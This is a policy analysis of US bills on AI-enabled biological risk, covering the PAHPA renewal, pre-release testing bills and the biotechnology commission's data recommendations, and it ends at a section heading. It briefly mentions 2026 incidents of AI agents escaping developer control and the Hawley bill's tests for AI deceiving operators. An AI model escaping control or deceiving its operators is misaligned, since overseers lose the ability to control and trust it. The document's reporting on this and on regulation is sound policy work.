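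Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill, the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, on 24 November 2026. The name keeps the abbreviation PAHPA but drops the word "pandemic". In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), Trahan spoke of measles and flu, and Dunn spoke of Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither statement mentions AI. The long bill could still include a short study of AI, so the omission suggests only that AI was not one of the sponsors' main selling points.

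At the start of December 2026, the PAHPA renewal was a House bill introduced a week earlier, 40 days before the end of the 119th Congress. It had missed the July session at which the Energy and Commerce Committee considered 20 health care bills. McDermott+ (2026), a health policy consultancy, thought several of those bills might end up in an end-of-year package. Such a package could also carry the PAHPA renewal, but that route failed in 2024.

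If the bill expires on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in a changed Senate. Democrats take the majority in the 120th Congress, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described Cassidy as the HELP Committee's outgoing chairman.

### Whether AI belongs in the preparedness law

Supporters of a narrow renewal can argue from this history that every addition gives someone a new reason to object or delay. PAHPA passed easily when it dealt mainly with preparedness programs. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans brought long-running arguments about drug prices and shortages into it, and hospitals and health departments have gone without a full renewal since. Supporters can also point out that the government commissioned the National Academies' study through the Defense Department while the renewal was stuck, which suggests that AI research need not wait for PAHPA.

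This is a good argument against using PAHPA to regulate AI companies. Rules on how developers test or release models would involve the commerce committees and a large industry, neither of which has much stake in hospital grants. It is a weaker argument against section 407, which added two pages, authorized no money and imposed no duties outside the government.

The case for including AI is that it could widen the range of pathogens an attacker could plausibly make. ASPR helps choose which countermeasures the government develops and stockpiles, and both choices depend on that range. If it widens, a stockpile built around familiar agents may be the wrong one.

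An AI assessment fits comfortably within PAHPA, but putting it only in this bill means waiting for a renewal that is already more than three years late. Congress designed the law to be renewed about every five years, and AI changes much faster than the law does.

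## AI bills that name biological weapons

The HELP Committee treated AI as a new problem for health preparedness. Other senators were working out how to regulate AI itself, and they considered biology one danger among many. On 25 July 2023, five days after HELP approved its preparedness bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on AI regulation. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

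The witnesses were the computer science professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (Hendrix, *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*, 2023). Senators from both parties nevertheless focused on the possibility of a biological attack, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

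### Amodei's warning

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the subcommittee that Anthropic had worked with outside biosecurity experts for six months to study the misuse of biology. Some steps in causing harm with biology require expertise that people can't find through Google or in textbooks, and they examined whether chatbots could supply it. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

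Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, if progress continued at the same rate and developers and governments did not put safeguards in place. His forecast concerned what models could do without safeguards, so a good safety record for products that have them would not refute it. Researchers still dispute how much help later models give.

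The senators had little means of checking the claim because Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", though he offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more. He based his extrapolation on growth in the number of chips used to train a model, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training methods. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. But they measure what goes into a model, and a much larger model might still give poor guidance to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

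Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests during development and again before release, with biological misuse among the first things tested. A model that did not meet set standards could not go on sale. He suggested putting NIST in charge because its job is measurement. He did not mention ASPR in his testimony, although a week earlier the HELP senators had wanted it to assess the same danger.

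### The Senate roadmap and the House task force

In autumn 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine private forums on AI. One of the three was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who also chairs the biotechnology commission. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that dealt with biology mainly through spending. They wanted money for the defense, homeland security and energy departments, among other agencies, to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. They also wanted to fund AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis, along with safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens.

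The four senators asked committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release, but did not recommend such a requirement themselves.

The House task force, led by the California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published its report in December 2024. It favored gradual regulation through existing agencies and found limited evidence for restricting models that anyone can download.

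### Three Senate bills

Two days after the House report, Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In February 2026, Young introduced S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026. The Senate referred all three bills to its Commerce Committee.

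| | S. 5616 (Romney) | S. 2938 (Hawley) | S. 3952 (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosponsors at introduction | Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Blumenthal | Cantwell, Blackburn, Hickenlooper |
| Models covered | General-purpose models, and models built for biology and certain other fields | All AI systems above the threshold | Any model whose developer volunteers it |
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | None |
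| Biological danger named | Biological threats | None; only "weaponization" | Biological threats, pandemics and biological weapons |
| Agency | New office in the Commerce Department | Energy Department | NIST, with the Energy Department for testing |
| Main duties of developers | Test the model, submit the results and protect the model from theft | Join a federal testing program and hand over materials on request | None |
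| Penalties | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | None |
| Last known status | Expired in January 2025 | In committee, June 2026 | In committee, April 2026 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) refers to the number of calculations used to train a model. It is a rough measure of ability, because models trained with more computing power are usually more capable.

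LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives the Hawley bill's status as of June, and BillTrack50 gives the Young bill's status as of April. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026.

### The Romney bill's power to block a model

S. 5616 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. A developer would run the test on its own model, notify the office that it wanted to release the model and submit the results. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If the office found the developer had not done enough to reduce the danger, it could forbid the release.

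The office would have to explain any ban. The developer could ask for a second review, also lasting up to 90 days, or appeal to the commerce secretary, who would have 90 days to decide. Only someone who knowingly released a banned model could be imprisoned, while other violations would carry the daily fines.

Unlike the 2023 risk assessment bill, the Romney bill required a measure of uplift. The office would first have to establish how well a person could create a biological or other threat without a model covered by the bill. It would then test how far the new model raised the risk above that baseline. This comparison is sensible, but people without a covered model could still use smaller ones. As those improved, the baseline would rise, and each new large model would seem to add less.

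The bill also addressed the shortage of AI expertise that made ASPR a doubtful choice to test models. It required the office's staff to include specialists in AI and biotechnology, and it required eight agencies, including the health department, to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

The Romney bill's definition includes models "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", but only if their training passed the same threshold as a general chatbot, 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of that figure, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A biological design tool between the two thresholds would have fallen under Biden's order but not the Romney bill.

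The bill defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so employees could have used a model without a review. It also did not explicitly require developers to wait for the office's decision before releasing a model. The commerce secretary could have settled that by regulation, since the bill allowed rules on timing. A clear waiting period in the law would have been safer, because a ban comes too late once a developer has published a model for download.

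The sponsors approached the subject as a matter of national security. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), from Sen. King's office, identifies Angus King as a member of the Armed Services Committee. The bill's findings cite a September 2023 hearing of a Senate homeland security subcommittee on threats from advanced technology. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Hassan's office, the five senators called their bill the first to deal exclusively with extreme national security risks from AI.

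AI policy groups welcomed the Romney-led bipartisan bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a basis for bipartisan work in the next Congress, according to the group's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, called it the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems" in the group's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*.

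Romney, who was about to retire, introduced the bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. AGORA lists it as defunct. No bill of this size could have passed in two weeks, so its failure is weak evidence of how much support it had.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

S. 2938 does not name biological weapons. It lists the kinds of incident that federal testers should look for, and the closest is "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the government. The others include an AI system escaping human control, deceiving its operators, endangering critical infrastructure or badly damaging the labor market. The energy secretary could test whether AI systems help with biological weapons under the weaponization heading, but the bill would not require it.

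The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). With the weights, government testers could run the model themselves without its usual safeguards. The bill calls for tests at least as aggressive as the methods people use to get around those safeguards, and allows for classified work. It would give the government much better access than the Romney bill, under which the developer ran the test and the office reviewed the results.

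The Hawley bill does not require a model to pass its tests before release. It forbids release only if the developer refuses to take part in the testing or withholds information. A company whose model gave effective instructions for making a pathogen could cooperate fully, receive a report describing the danger, and still release the model.

The sponsors meant the program to gather evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering standards, licensing and monitoring of computing power. The program would also develop options for handling AI that surpasses humans in most fields, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

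Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. The description is fair, since a company would be fined at least $1 million a day for not taking part. The prediction is less certain, because Congress would have to pass another law to create permanent rules. The blog also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, which is a problem for a department that would have to hire testers within three months.

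The idea could become law as part of a larger bill. A broad draft AI bill from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a title on risk. In that title, the sections on the duty to participate and the evaluation program have the same headings as those in the Hawley bill. Blackburn was one of five senators at the 2023 hearing, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).

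### The Young bill

S. 3952 would permanently establish CAISI, the testing center at NIST, in law. The center's purpose is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI, and most of its 17 listed functions have little to do with weapons. One is to examine safeguards against the "unintended use" of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Another is to speed up national standards for AI in fields including biotechnology. A third concerns the quality of the biological and other scientific data that developers use for training.

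The bill covers biological design tools more directly than the other two. NIST and the Energy Department would set up a joint testing program and give priority to security weaknesses, including biological threats. They would also have to consider whether their tests suit systems that are trained mainly on biological sequences and could contribute to "a pandemic or biological weapon". The bill sets no compute threshold, so even a small design tool would qualify.

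The bill's weakness is that nobody has to submit a model. CAISI would work from public information and whatever companies chose to share, and the bill expressly denies NIST any new enforcement power. Companies with careful safety teams would probably take part, since many already cooperate with government testers, but a developer that had skipped biological testing to save time would have good reason not to.

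The Commerce Committee approved S. 4178, an earlier version of the voluntary testing bill, on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, but the full Senate never passed it. The committee has not approved either of the mandatory testing bills.

### Proposals in 2026

Interest in binding rules grew sharply in 2026, after AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. Most of the new proposals were responses to those incidents and to cyberattacks, and covered biology as one of several other dangers.

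The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Trahan is also a sponsor of the PAHPA renewal. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the act covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also stop states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand.

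An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A July bill from Lieu would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

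In September, a bipartisan group of senators was drafting a bill that Gold expected within days (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

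Two proposals from October explicitly mention biology. The first came from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat. Under her framework, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, including chemical and biological threats, and outside auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that developers would have to give testers the access they needed. The framework goes much further than the Young bill, which Cantwell cosponsored in February and which requires nothing of developers.

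Anthropic drafted the other bill, and its representatives took it privately to lawmakers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites reporting by Politico.

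The draft would require developers to test their models and have independent evaluators examine them. This is still a lower barrier to release than Amodei's 2023 proposal, under which a developer would have had to show that a model met the standards. Under the 2026 draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, which is hard when nobody has yet tried to build the weapon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

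Democrats won both chambers in November, so Cantwell could again chair the Commerce Committee, as she did until 2025. They will have 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), four short of the number usually needed to end debate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

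### Whether to test models before release

The best reason to test a model before publishing its weights is that the developer cannot get them back, and users can strip out the safeguards. If the model turns out to give useful help with a pathogen, it is too late to prevent that. This reason applies less strongly to a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the chatbot after finding a problem, although someone may have used it in the meantime.

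A second reason is that voluntary testing depends on every developer being careful. Amodei warned in 2023 that some would not behave responsibly even if Anthropic and others did. He also mentioned criminals who might steal a model or build their own. Testing before release would not prevent either, so the Romney bill also included security standards against theft.

The objection about cost is mainly about time. A company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can pay for biological tests, and smaller companies would fall below the threshold. But a 90-day review is long in an industry that replaces its models several times a year, and a ban followed by an appeal could double the wait. Amodei conceded that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and said this might be necessary.

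Opponents of AI regulation often cite a much larger figure from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. It also concerns the burden of many different state laws, so it does not show what one federal test would cost.

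If American companies must wait for approval and Chinese companies do not, the United States could fall behind China while dangerous models still reach the public from abroad. The Romney bill covered any large model accessible to American users, including foreign ones, but American officials would struggle to enforce it against a company in China that published its model's weights online. The DeepSeek report that Budd and Markey cited in 2025 shows that this is a practical concern.

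Still, this objection shows the limits of testing more than it shows that Congress should not require it. Testing American models would remove one source of help even if others remained. How much of its lead the country would lose depends on the length of the delay, which Congress could shorten by having testers work alongside the developer during training, as Amodei suggested. To keep the country from falling behind, he proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips, giving American companies time to meet stricter standards.

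The compute threshold is the weakest part of both mandatory bills. Amodei estimated that training methods become about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations three years later, and the law would not cover the new model. The threshold would also cover large models with little knowledge of biology but not smaller design tools.

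Congress could lower the threshold, but neither bill makes that easy. The Romney bill would let the commerce secretary only recommend changes, and the Hawley bill requires a joint resolution of Congress before a new definition takes effect. Cantwell's framework would instead cover systems according to the harm they could cause. This fits the danger better, but officials may need to test a model to learn whether the law requires them to test it. A separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data, as in Biden's order, would be a simpler way to cover the larger design tools.

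Even if the right models are covered, the tests might not be good enough. In 2023 Amodei said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that it was hard to learn everything a model could do wrong without releasing it widely. If a model gives dangerous help during testing, that is good grounds for delaying its release, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights. A pass is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a user may later find a question that the testers did not think to ask.

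## The biotechnology commission's 2025 recommendations on AI

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wanted the United States to combine AI and biology faster than China, whereas the senators who wrote the AI testing bills focused on detecting a danger. Most of the commission's AI proposals concern the data, laboratories and computing power that researchers would need. Its members also discussed misuse, but mainly as a reason to reform laboratory oversight.

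### The commission and its members

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in section 1091 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022. According to the commission's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), Congress asked it to review how emerging biotechnology affects national security and to suggest practical ways to preserve American dominance in the field. The commissioners took national security to include health, food and energy as well as defense.

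House and Senate members from both parties appointed the 11 commissioners, four of whom sit in Congress. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the commission. The other three are Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. Michelle Rozo is vice chair, and the remaining members are Paul Arcangeli, Angela Belcher, Dawn Meyerriecks, Eric Schmidt, Alexander Titus and Dov Zakheim. The commission described its seven outside members as industry leaders, academic experts and former defense and intelligence officials, and did not mention public health, the field of ASPR and the HELP Committee.

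Two of the commissioners had already worked on national AI policy. Young helped organize the Senate's AI forums in 2023, while the commission was doing its research. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that finished its work in 2021.

The commission sent its report to the president and the congressional defense committees, which include the two Armed Services committees but not HELP or House Energy and Commerce. By law, the commission would dissolve in October 2026, 18 months after the report's publication, unless Congress extended it. It planned to spend those months helping members of Congress introduce and pass its proposals.

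### The early proposals and the biosecurity groups' reply

In an interim report in December 2023, the commission set itself three aims: preparing the government for an "age of biology", speeding up innovation and protecting against misuse. On misuse, it noted that the United States had no codified best practices for screening DNA orders or for building safeguards into the machines that make DNA. It also suggested that monitoring wastewater could give early warning of a biological threat.

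The commission then published a paper of policy options on AI and biology on 31 January 2024. Four organizations responded in April: the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology program and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. The first three had endorsed the Markey–Budd bills in 2023, so the commission heard from many of the same biosecurity advocates as the HELP senators.

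Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues supported most of the options, as the title of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Leaders in biosecurity commend NSCEB Interim Report and AIxBio policy options paper* (2024) suggests. But their *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (2024) asked for firmer safeguards on nearly every one.

| Option in January 2024 | What the groups asked for in April 2024 | Closest proposal in the 2025 report |
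|---|---|---|
| A consortium on AI and biology | Use it to share information about serious biological risks | Regular forums with industry and academia, within 4.4a |
| An analysis of how the United States compares with its rivals | Do not base safety policy mainly on competition | 1.3a, an Office of Global Competition Analysis |
| An independent group to assess risks | Define its duties and the models it covers first | Risk assessment by a new federal entity, within 4.4a |
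| Standards for potentially harmful algorithms | Review such algorithms before publication | No recommendation of its own |
| A national network of remotely controlled laboratories | Check users, samples and experiment logs from the start | 4.1d |
| Common formats for biological data | Take special care with data that could raise pandemic risks | 4.1a and 4.1b |

The groups also made two requests that were not among the options. The first was mandatory testing of highly capable AI models before release. Testers would check at least whether a model could help someone revive a virus with pandemic potential that is extinct or exists only in laboratories and virus collections. They would also check whether it could help someone create a new or enhanced pathogen able to start a pandemic. If a model failed, the developer could limit its training data, try to make it "unlearn" dangerous information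 or keep dangerous output from reaching the public.

The second request was mandatory DNA synthesis screening, including for buyers and suppliers without federal funding. The commission was already considering the subject. Hopkins and colleagues agreed that screening was critical, but also wanted the government to act earlier, while a dangerous design was still only information on a computer.

They argued that concentrating on pandemics would let the great majority of work on AI and biology go ahead unhindered. This sensibly answers the worry that safety rules would slow the whole field, provided testers can tell which models pose a pandemic risk without examining every model at length. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the assessment group to sort models into tiers, which would help, but they left the government to decide which models to test.

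### The argument about China

The commission published its final report in April 2025, after interviewing more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries. All 11 commissioners supported it. They concluded that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had to act within three years or risk a setback it might never recover from.

The commission expected China to repeat its strategy from other industries, in which Chinese companies would buy or steal foreign technology and expand production with state help until other countries depended on them. Its main example was WuXi AppTec, a large drug manufacturer. In a 2024 survey by an industry group, 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on WuXi or other Chinese contractors for at least part of their manufacturing. The figure covers all Chinese contractors and any amount of work, so it doesn't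 measure how severe the dependence is.

The commission thought AI made the contest more urgent because it could compress decades of biological progress into a few years. The commissioners cited BioMap, a company with offices in Beijing and Palo Alto, which had announced a life sciences model with more than 100 billion parameters. BioMap called it the largest of its kind, though a larger model does not always make better predictions.

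The commission has a stronger argument based on research citations. In 2010, American researchers wrote 45 percent of the most highly cited papers on synthetic biology, and Chinese researchers wrote 13 percent. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. But synthetic biology is only one part of biotechnology, and the commission acknowledged elsewhere in the report that the United States still led in biotechnology research and development overall. The citation numbers justify concern about China's speed, but they only weakly support the prediction that America could never catch up.

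The commission proposed to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". It made 49 recommendations and asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, partly to attract private investment. The recommendations begin with a biotechnology office in the White House and also cover factories, military purchasing, visas and trade. The commission marked 18 as top priorities, writing that Congress "must" adopt them, and used "should" for nearly all the rest.

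Nine of the recommendations bear most directly on AI and biology.

| Number | Proposal | Who would act | Means | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1a | Web of Biological Data | Energy Department | A single point of access to biological data | $700 million |
| 4.1b | Standards for AI-ready data | NIST | Definitions, then a condition of federal funding | $890 million |
| 4.1c | Sequencing Public Lands Initiative | Interior Department | Reading the genomes of plants, animals and microbes | $355 million |
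| 4.1d | Network of cloud laboratories | National Science Foundation | Grants for new automated laboratories | $80 million |
| 4.2a | Keeping sensitive data from China | Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Hearings, and new legal powers if needed | No new money |
| 4.3a | Centers for Biotechnology | Energy Department | Six centers at national laboratories | $1.2 billion |
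| 4.3b | Making biology predictable to engineer | Several agencies, with White House coordination | Research funding and rewards for results | $5 billion |
| 4.4a | Safe, secure and responsible biotechnology | A new entity, preferably in the Commerce Department | Research, standards, licensing and enforcement | $1.04 billion |
| 6.1d | Sharing data with other countries | State Department | Reciprocal agreements | $50 million |

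The nine would cost about $9.3 billion, or three-fifths of the total. Much of that would pay for ordinary laboratory research, so the sum does not measure spending on AI.

### Biological data as a strategic resource

Biological design tools need data from laboratory measurements of living things. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology therefore argued that the country with the best biological data would also have an advantage in AI.

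The commission's best evidence for the value of good data is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its creators relied on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that scientists had built over decades, mostly by working out one structure at a time. The collection was unusually easy to use for AI because it requires contributors to describe their data in detail and meet quality standards. The example is strong, but it is less clear that other areas of biology would yield such results, since a protein's shape is easier to define and check than the behavior of a whole cell.

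Most American biological data is hard to use because federal agencies organize their large collections in different ways. Even the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which has one of the world's most comprehensive genomic databases, spreads its holdings across separate databases that it did not design to work together. A researcher may need months to assemble the data for a single question.

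Under recommendation 4.1a, the Energy Department would build the Web of Biological Data, a single point of access to these collections. In the first two years, the department would choose a national laboratory to manage the Web, test the system with NIST and report its progress to Congress. The managers would then begin connecting all existing data from federally funded research. The Web would also hold new data and offer tools for analysis.

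Recommendation 4.1b would have NIST define "AI-ready" biological data. NIST would spend two years writing the definition and checking that it did not overburden researchers, then three years putting it into effect. At a minimum, AI-ready data would have to meet six conditions:

- They work with the Web of Biological Data.
- Software can read the accompanying description of how researchers produced them.
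- Researchers can convert them to a common scale and combine them with other data.
- They include all the experiment's controls and results.
- The original, unprocessed measurements are available.
- Other software can request them automatically within a year of their collection.

NIST would set a minimum size below which datasets would not have to comply, and agencies could allow other exemptions case by case. The commission wanted to impose the requirement through the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts. This is an odd choice because universities usually receive federal research money as grants, which follow other rules. Congress would probably have to add the requirement to grants as well to reach most academic laboratories.

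The cost of 4.1b is also uncertain. An appendix on data standards gives $640 million, with $20 million in each of the first two years and $200 million in each of the next three. The commission's funding table gives $890 million without explaining the difference. The table's total is $15.14 billion, so using the lower figure would bring the program to just under the $15 billion that the commission called a minimum.

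Recommendation 4.1c would produce new data by having the Interior Department sequence organisms in five national parks, then in 20 more, and finally on other federal land. The commission hoped researchers would find useful biology in extreme places such as Yellowstone's hot springs. The initiative would include bacteria and other microbes but exclude human data, which would avoid many privacy problems.

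### From a laboratory reading to training data

To see what the AI-ready conditions would involve, suppose a university laboratory with federal funding wants a better enzyme for breaking down plastic. Its researchers make 1,000 variants of a known enzyme and record the genetic sequence of each one. They mix each variant with a test material that glows as the enzyme breaks it down, and an instrument measures the brightness.

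Variant 17 gives a reading of 4,200. That number means little outside the laboratory, because it depends on the instrument. The researchers have therefore also measured a sample with no enzyme, which reads 200, and a sample with the original enzyme, which reads 2,200. They subtract the background reading of 200 from both enzyme readings and divide one by the other:

(4,200 − 200) ÷ (2,200 − 200) = 2

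Variant 17 is twice as active as the original. A second laboratory might test the same variant on an instrument with a different scale and get readings of 0.9 for the variant, 0.1 for the empty sample and 0.5 for the original enzyme. The calculation again gives 2, so a developer can put both results in one dataset. This conversion requires the control samples, so the commission wanted researchers to supply them along with the raw readings.

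The researchers would next record the temperature, acidity and type of instrument in a form that software can read. They would keep the failed variants in the dataset, because a model trained only on successes has little chance to learn which changes ruin an enzyme. Within a year of collecting the data, they would connect the dataset to the Web. A developer could then combine it with similar datasets and train a model to predict an enzyme's activity from its sequence.

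Access controls would apply when the dataset was added to the Web and whenever someone asked to use it. The enzyme sequences and activity scores would probably be open, like most data that do not come from people. If a company had contributed its method for producing the enzyme in bulk, the managers might restrict it as a trade secret. If the original enzyme came from a patient's gut bacteria, they would need to restrict the patient's medical records much more tightly, in line with privacy law.

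These controls would protect the data but not necessarily a model trained on them. The commission's plan for the Web does not specify whether someone with permission to use restricted data could publish a model trained on the data.

The same steps would work for a far more dangerous dataset, such as measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread. The commission distinguished human from non-human data, health data from other human data, and data on what a biological system is from data on what it does. It suggested particular care with data on what a system does, because they give key insights into biology. None of these distinctions depends on whether the data could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

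Managers could still restrict such a dataset, because the commission presented its list as incomplete and wanted them to decide most restrictions case by case. But the commission had good reason to address the problem directly. Hopkins and colleagues had asked a year earlier for careful rules on data that pose pandemic risks, and President Biden's October 2023 order had raised a similar concern about government-held data. A short list of restricted pathogen data would leave data on the plastic-eating enzyme, and nearly everything else, open to researchers.

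### Laboratories and computing power

Better standards help only if researchers can afford to produce the data. Recommendation 4.1d would have the National Science Foundation create a network of cloud laboratories, where scientists program robots over the internet to run biological experiments. The foundation would first survey existing facilities, then award grants for at least two new laboratories and later for at least three more. If the foundation spent all $80 million on five laboratories, each would get an average of $16 million.

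The commission saw cloud laboratories as a way to generate large amounts of consistent data and to serve researchers who could not afford their own robots. These laboratories could also make it easier to turn a computer's design into a physical organism, so Hopkins and colleagues wanted operators to verify samples, check customers and keep records of experiments. The commission's 2025 plan for the network does not mention these checks. The foundation could make them a condition of its grants, at little cost compared with the robots.

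Under recommendation 4.3a, the Energy Department would set up six Centers for Biotechnology within its 17 national laboratories, at an average of $200 million each. Researchers from universities and companies could use their supercomputers and advanced instruments. The commission also said that the country lacks facilities for testing biological risks, but it did not specify that anyone would use them to test AI models.

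Recommendation 4.3b is the most expensive of the 49. It would provide at least $5 billion, a third of the program's total, to make biology "predictably engineerable". Engineers can usually calculate how a bridge or a circuit will behave before they build it, but biologists often have to make a modified cell to learn what it will do. The money would fund work on how genes produce an organism's traits, more precise gene-editing tools and a "digital twin", a computer model detailed enough to predict what a cell will do.

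AI would contribute to much of this research. The commission wanted better biological design tools and language models trained on DNA and protein sequences, but it did not say how much of the $5 billion should go to them. It also called for "safe integration" of design tools into research. In its explanation, the commission wrote that such tools can help design viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, and will make research faster, but it did not describe any safety measures.

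### Controls on sensitive data

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology objected that China collects biological data from around the world while closing off its own. Chinese companies and researchers can use public databases, and in some cases they can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans. The commission feared that the Chinese government would use this data to track people and train AI for military purposes.

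A 2024 executive order already restricted transfers of bulk personal data to certain countries, and the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, passed the same year, limited sales by data brokers. The commission worried that a later president could reverse the order or a court could strike it down. Under recommendation 4.2a, Congress would question Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission officials about how well the controls worked and pass new laws where it found gaps. A related recommendation, 2.4a, would have the Department of Homeland Security treat biotechnology data as part of the country's critical infrastructure.

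Recommendation 4.2a defines sensitive data narrowly, as data that could identify a person or a group of people, such as human genomes. The commission wanted Congress to keep the categories under review, because data that seem harmless can later turn out to be revealing. For example, scientists once thought that data about gut microbes revealed nothing about their host, but large studies found patterns distinctive enough to identify individuals.

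This definition is meant to protect privacy and counter espionage. It would not cover a dataset on dangerous viruses that contained no information about patients. Congress could therefore carry out recommendation 4.2a in full and still leave the most worrying data for biosecurity unprotected.

Data controls also have a practical limit, which the commission described in its chapter on defense. Export controls slowed China's progress in advanced computer chips because only a few companies make the necessary equipment. But much of biotechnology's value lies in people, data and know-how, which are harder to contain, and the United States can't get a dataset back once someone has copied it.

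The commission wanted to keep American data open to some countries. Recommendation 6.1d would have the State Department negotiate exchanges with countries such as the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which hold data on organisms and biological processes that American collections lack. The agreements would set common rules on informed consent and data quality and require each country to share its own data in return.

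### A new body for biosafety and biosecurity

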